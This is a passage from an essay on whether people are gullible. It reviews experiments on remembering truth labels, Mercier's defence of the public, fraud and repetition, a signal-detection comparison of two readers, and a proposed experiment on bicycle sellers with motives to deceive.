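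Other researchers have used statistical models to separate memory from guessing. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) reports an experiment in which 208 people read claims about invented products. Most of the claims carried a badge saying that a consumer institute had found them true or false. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should remember the "false" badges better. When most of the claims were true, the model estimated that people remembered 62 per cent of the "true" badges and 66 per cent of the "false" ones on claims they recognised. When most were false, the estimates were 61 per cent for "true" badges and 57 per cent for "false" ones. Neither gap was larger than chance could explain.

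People who have forgotten a statement's label seem to guess it from how plausible the statement sounds. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found this with 328 participants and statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", which is true. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with real-world claims. When the claims were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. When the claims were implausible, they more often mistook true ones for false, a reversal that would not occur if people accepted every claim at first.

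These results count heavily against the idea that people have to believe whatever they understand, but they do not show that people are good at ignoring falsehoods. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, suspected that lists of unrelated sentences made falsehoods unusually easy to reject, so they returned to the crime reports. A man and a woman took turns reading each report aloud to 74 students, who knew that everything one of the two said was false. The students still judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime sound worse. Those who only listened were no better at ignoring the false statements than the half who also had to count the forms of a French verb.

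This finding is a problem for Gilbert and colleagues, who thought that people can reject falsehoods if nothing distracts them. It also makes people look more credulous, because these listeners were clearly warned and not distracted. A vivid detail can influence the prison sentence someone recommends even if they don't believe it, as presumably happens when a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence. But Pantazi and colleagues also found that people misremembered false statements as true, which is harder to explain that way.

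### Trust where trust is cheap

Nobody in these experiments stood to gain by persuading the students that a twyrin is a doctor. The experimenters showed them false sentences but also told them which ones were false, and a student who got one wrong lost nothing. Even in the crime reports, only the criminal had anything to lose. The experiments are therefore a poor test of how vigilant people are when someone might gain by deceiving them.

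A sensible listener will believe many falsehoods of this kind. Suppose she hears 100 trivial claims a day, of which five are false. Each false belief does her a tenth of a penny's worth of harm, and checking a claim takes a penny's worth of effort. Checking them all would take £1 worth of effort a day and prevent half a penny's worth of harm. It is therefore reasonable for her to check none of them, even though she will pick up more than 1,800 false beliefs a year.

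A critic who concludes from those beliefs that she is credulous in general has to assume that she would be equally careless with a car dealer. But the question is whether people become more careful when a speaker has a motive. In the experiment on favourite and least favourite courses, judges who knew what the speakers would gain used that knowledge very well.

Still, accepting trivial falsehoods can reveal weaknesses that matter elsewhere. If distraction makes people worse at rejecting falsehoods, a salesman can exploit this by hurrying his customers. A trivial belief may also become important later. A walker who idly accepts a false claim that a certain berry is edible is in no danger from it until she gets lost and is hungry enough to eat the berry.

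### Mercier's defence of the public

Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers who studied why people share interesting news, has made the best-known case that people are not gullible. In a 2017 article, *How Gullible Are We?*, and his 2020 book, *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people are generally good at deciding whom to trust, and that they are too hard to influence rather than too easy. His evolutionary argument is essentially the one Sperber and colleagues made.

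In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier says that the main problem today is people rejecting accurate information. Those who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have heard the correct account and dismissed it. The combined studies of news judgements are consistent with this, since people in them doubted true stories slightly more than they believed false ones.

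The examples are weaker evidence than the studies. Anyone who believes that an election was stolen must also reject the claim that it was fair, so they have made both mistakes, but that doesn't show which came first. Credulity could be the cause of stubbornness, since a man might believe a false story as soon as he hears it and then reject every correction because it conflicts with what he now believes.

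Mercier also argues that many people who profess false beliefs do not act on them. An employee who has seen her boss shredding incriminating documents will probably keep quiet for fear of losing her job. People who say the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to say so openly, even though an agency capable of mass murder would be a danger to them. According to UnHerd, Mercier found that even vocal believers in a flat Earth keep that belief separate from the rest of their lives.

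If these beliefs have so little effect, it is easy to see why people are careless about them. But a harmless belief can still go beyond the evidence, so the charge of credulity is less important but not refuted. Some of these beliefs also do harm. When a parent acts on one by refusing a vaccine, her child may fall ill.

Mercier accepts that people make some serious mistakes. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book, he treats belief in false confessions and quack medicine as "bugs in otherwise well-functioning cognitive mechanisms". This explanation works well for false confessions, because people who judge claims by motive will predictably believe them. But the theory has to predict which mistakes people will make, because if a defender can call any mistake a bug afterwards, no amount of credulity could count against it.

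Mercier's treatment of advertising has a similar weakness. If two brands of toothpaste are nearly identical, a shopper loses nothing by choosing the one with the more appealing advertisement, so he doesn't consider her gullible. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees, but points out that responding to such small cues also gives other people opportunities to manipulate or deceive. A shopper who chose her pension by its advertising could lose a great deal.

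### Fraud and repetition

Victims of fraud are the hardest case for Mercier. A swindler has an obvious motive to deceive, and his victim may lose her savings, so people should be most suspicious here. Nobody can explain the victims' trust by saying that they had little to lose.

Some frauds succeed because they hide the motive. A man who rings a customer and claims to be from her bank's security department seems to want to protect her money. If she asks herself what he would gain by lying, she may think he would gain nothing, because she is wrong about who he is. She can make this mistake while considering his motives, and it shows that considering them can make people easier to deceive, as it can with a false confession.

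This does not excuse a customer who believes a salesman's promise that an investment will pay 20 per cent a year without risk. She knows he earns a commission on it, and the promise is implausible. She is credulous if she has only his word for it, but if her neighbours have been receiving their 20 per cent, perhaps out of newer customers' money, she has at least some evidence.

But the existence of fraud doesn't show how many people are like her. Suppose a swindler rings 10,000 people and 20 of them lose £5,000 each. He makes £100,000, although 99.8 per cent of the people he rang kept their money. Fraud records omit those who refused, as well as anyone who lost money by hanging up on a genuine warning from the bank. Even a small risk adds up over a lifetime, though, and someone who receives 50 such calls, with the same 0.2 per cent risk each time, has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing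 money at least once.

The effect of repetition on belief is another strong reply to Mercier. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues describe this effect as well documented. But ten showings of an advertisement, like the copied reports of the spinach error, all come from one source, and the company has paid for the repetition. A shopper who believes the advertisement more after the tenth showing believes it more than her evidence warrants.

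### Two readers with the same ability

Critics who list people's false beliefs are counting only one kind of mistake. Suppose two readers each judge 100 true statements and 100 false ones:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 90% | 70% |
| False statements accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Mistakes out of 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bias (c) | −0.38 | +0.38 |

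A holds 30 false beliefs and has rejected 10 true statements, while B holds 10 false beliefs and has rejected 30 true statements. Someone who counted only false beliefs might call A three times as gullible, because that count leaves out the true statements each person rejected.

The last two rows measure discernment and bias by signal detection theory, a mathematical model of how people tell two kinds of thing apart. The theory assumes that statements vary in how plausible they seem to the reader, and that she accepts those above some threshold. The plausibility of the true statements follows a bell curve, and that of the false statements follows another of the same width, centred lower down. Discernment, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between them. A negative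 value means that she leans towards belief. The formulas are:

d′ = z(share of true accepted) − z(share of false accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true accepted) + z(share of false accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 1.28 for 90 per cent, 0.52 for 70 per cent, −0.52 for 30 per cent and −1.28 for 10 per cent. For reader A, d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.8, and c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.52), or −0.38. For reader B, d′ is the same and c is +0.38, so the two readers differ only in their thresholds.

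Which threshold is better depends on how many of the statements are true. If 900 of 1,000 everyday remarks were true, A would make 120 mistakes and B 280. If only 100 were true, A would make 280 and B 120.

The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does:

best c = ln(odds that a statement is false × relative harm) ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and relative harm is the harm done by believing a falsehood divided by the harm done by rejecting a truth. When 900 remarks in 1,000 are true, the odds that a remark is false are 1 to 9. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is about −1.2. A reader with that threshold would accept about 98 per cent of the true remarks and 62 per cent of the false ones, making about 80 mistakes in total. She would be the most accurate of the three readers, but she would believe twice as many falsehoods as A, so a critic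 who counted only those would call her the most gullible.

With the same remarks, A's threshold would be best if believing a falsehood did about 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a truth, and B's would be best if it did about 18 times as much. The same sensible person might therefore act like A when a stranger recommends a café and like B when a stranger recommends an investment, even if she thought the two claims equally likely to be true, because she would require more confidence before acting on the second.

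### What a fair test would need

To test whether people are credulous, an experimenter would have to vary both the speaker's motive and the listener's stakes, include true claims, and count both false claims accepted and true claims rejected. Suppose participants buy and sell second-hand bicycles. Each seller inspects a bicycle and tells a buyer whether its brakes work. In half the rounds the seller earns a bonus if the buyer believes the brakes work, and in the other half his earnings don't depend on what she believes. Separately, a mistake costs the buyer 10p in some rounds and £10 in others. She knows whether the seller can earn a bonus and how much a mistake would cost her, and she can accept the claim, reject it, say she is unsure, or pay to have the brakes checked.

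The sellers should decide for themselves whether to lie. If the experimenter made the same share of claims false with and without a bonus, buyers would be wrong to trust sellers less when they had a bonus. When sellers choose, the experimenter can measure how much less reliable the bonus makes their claims, calculate how much buyers should trust each kind of claim, and call buyers credulous only if they trust it more than that.

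Credulous buyers would accept almost as many false claims when the seller had a bonus and £10 was at stake as when neither condition applied. Selective buyers would accept fewer false claims in the rounds with a bonus and £10 at stake, and probably fewer true ones too. Buyers who distrusted everybody would do well against dishonest sellers but would turn down many good bicycles.

This test would be easier than real life, because telling buyers about the bonus prompts them to consider it. A harder version would let sellers conceal the bonus, as a phone scammer pretending to be from a bank conceals his motive. Another version could repeat some of the claims to test whether repetition still increases belief when the speaker clearly has something to gain. Researchers would still need evidence from real frauds, because no experimenter could ethically put a participant's life savings at risk.

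The existing kinds of evidence each meet only some of these conditions:

| | Speaker has a motive | Listener has something to lose | Counts both kinds of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twyrins and glarks | No | No | Yes |
| Crime reports with labelled falsehoods | No | No | Yes |
| Lists of popular false beliefs | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Records of fraud | Yes | Yes | No |

Questionnaires on which people rate their own gullibility do worse than any of these. They ask people how far they agree that, for example, they are easily fooled. Nobody has to judge whether any claim is true, so the answers can't show discernment or bias. Someone who has never noticed being cheated may score low, while a careful person who remembers one expensive swindle may score high.

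Such a questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what people believe. Questionnaires about trust, which ask similar questions, have had mixed results. In three studies with a total of 679 participants, Bertram and colleagues asked people how much they trusted others and had them judge obscure statements, such as that drinking alcohol lowers the body's core temperature. More trusting people were no more likely to judge the statements true. In the first study the statements had no speaker to trust, but the result was the same when the researchers set the statements in a courtroom. Bertram and colleagues also cite work by Levine and others in which more trusting people were more inclined to think that speakers were honest. General trust in others may therefore affect whether people think a speaker is lying more than whether they believe a bare statement of fact.
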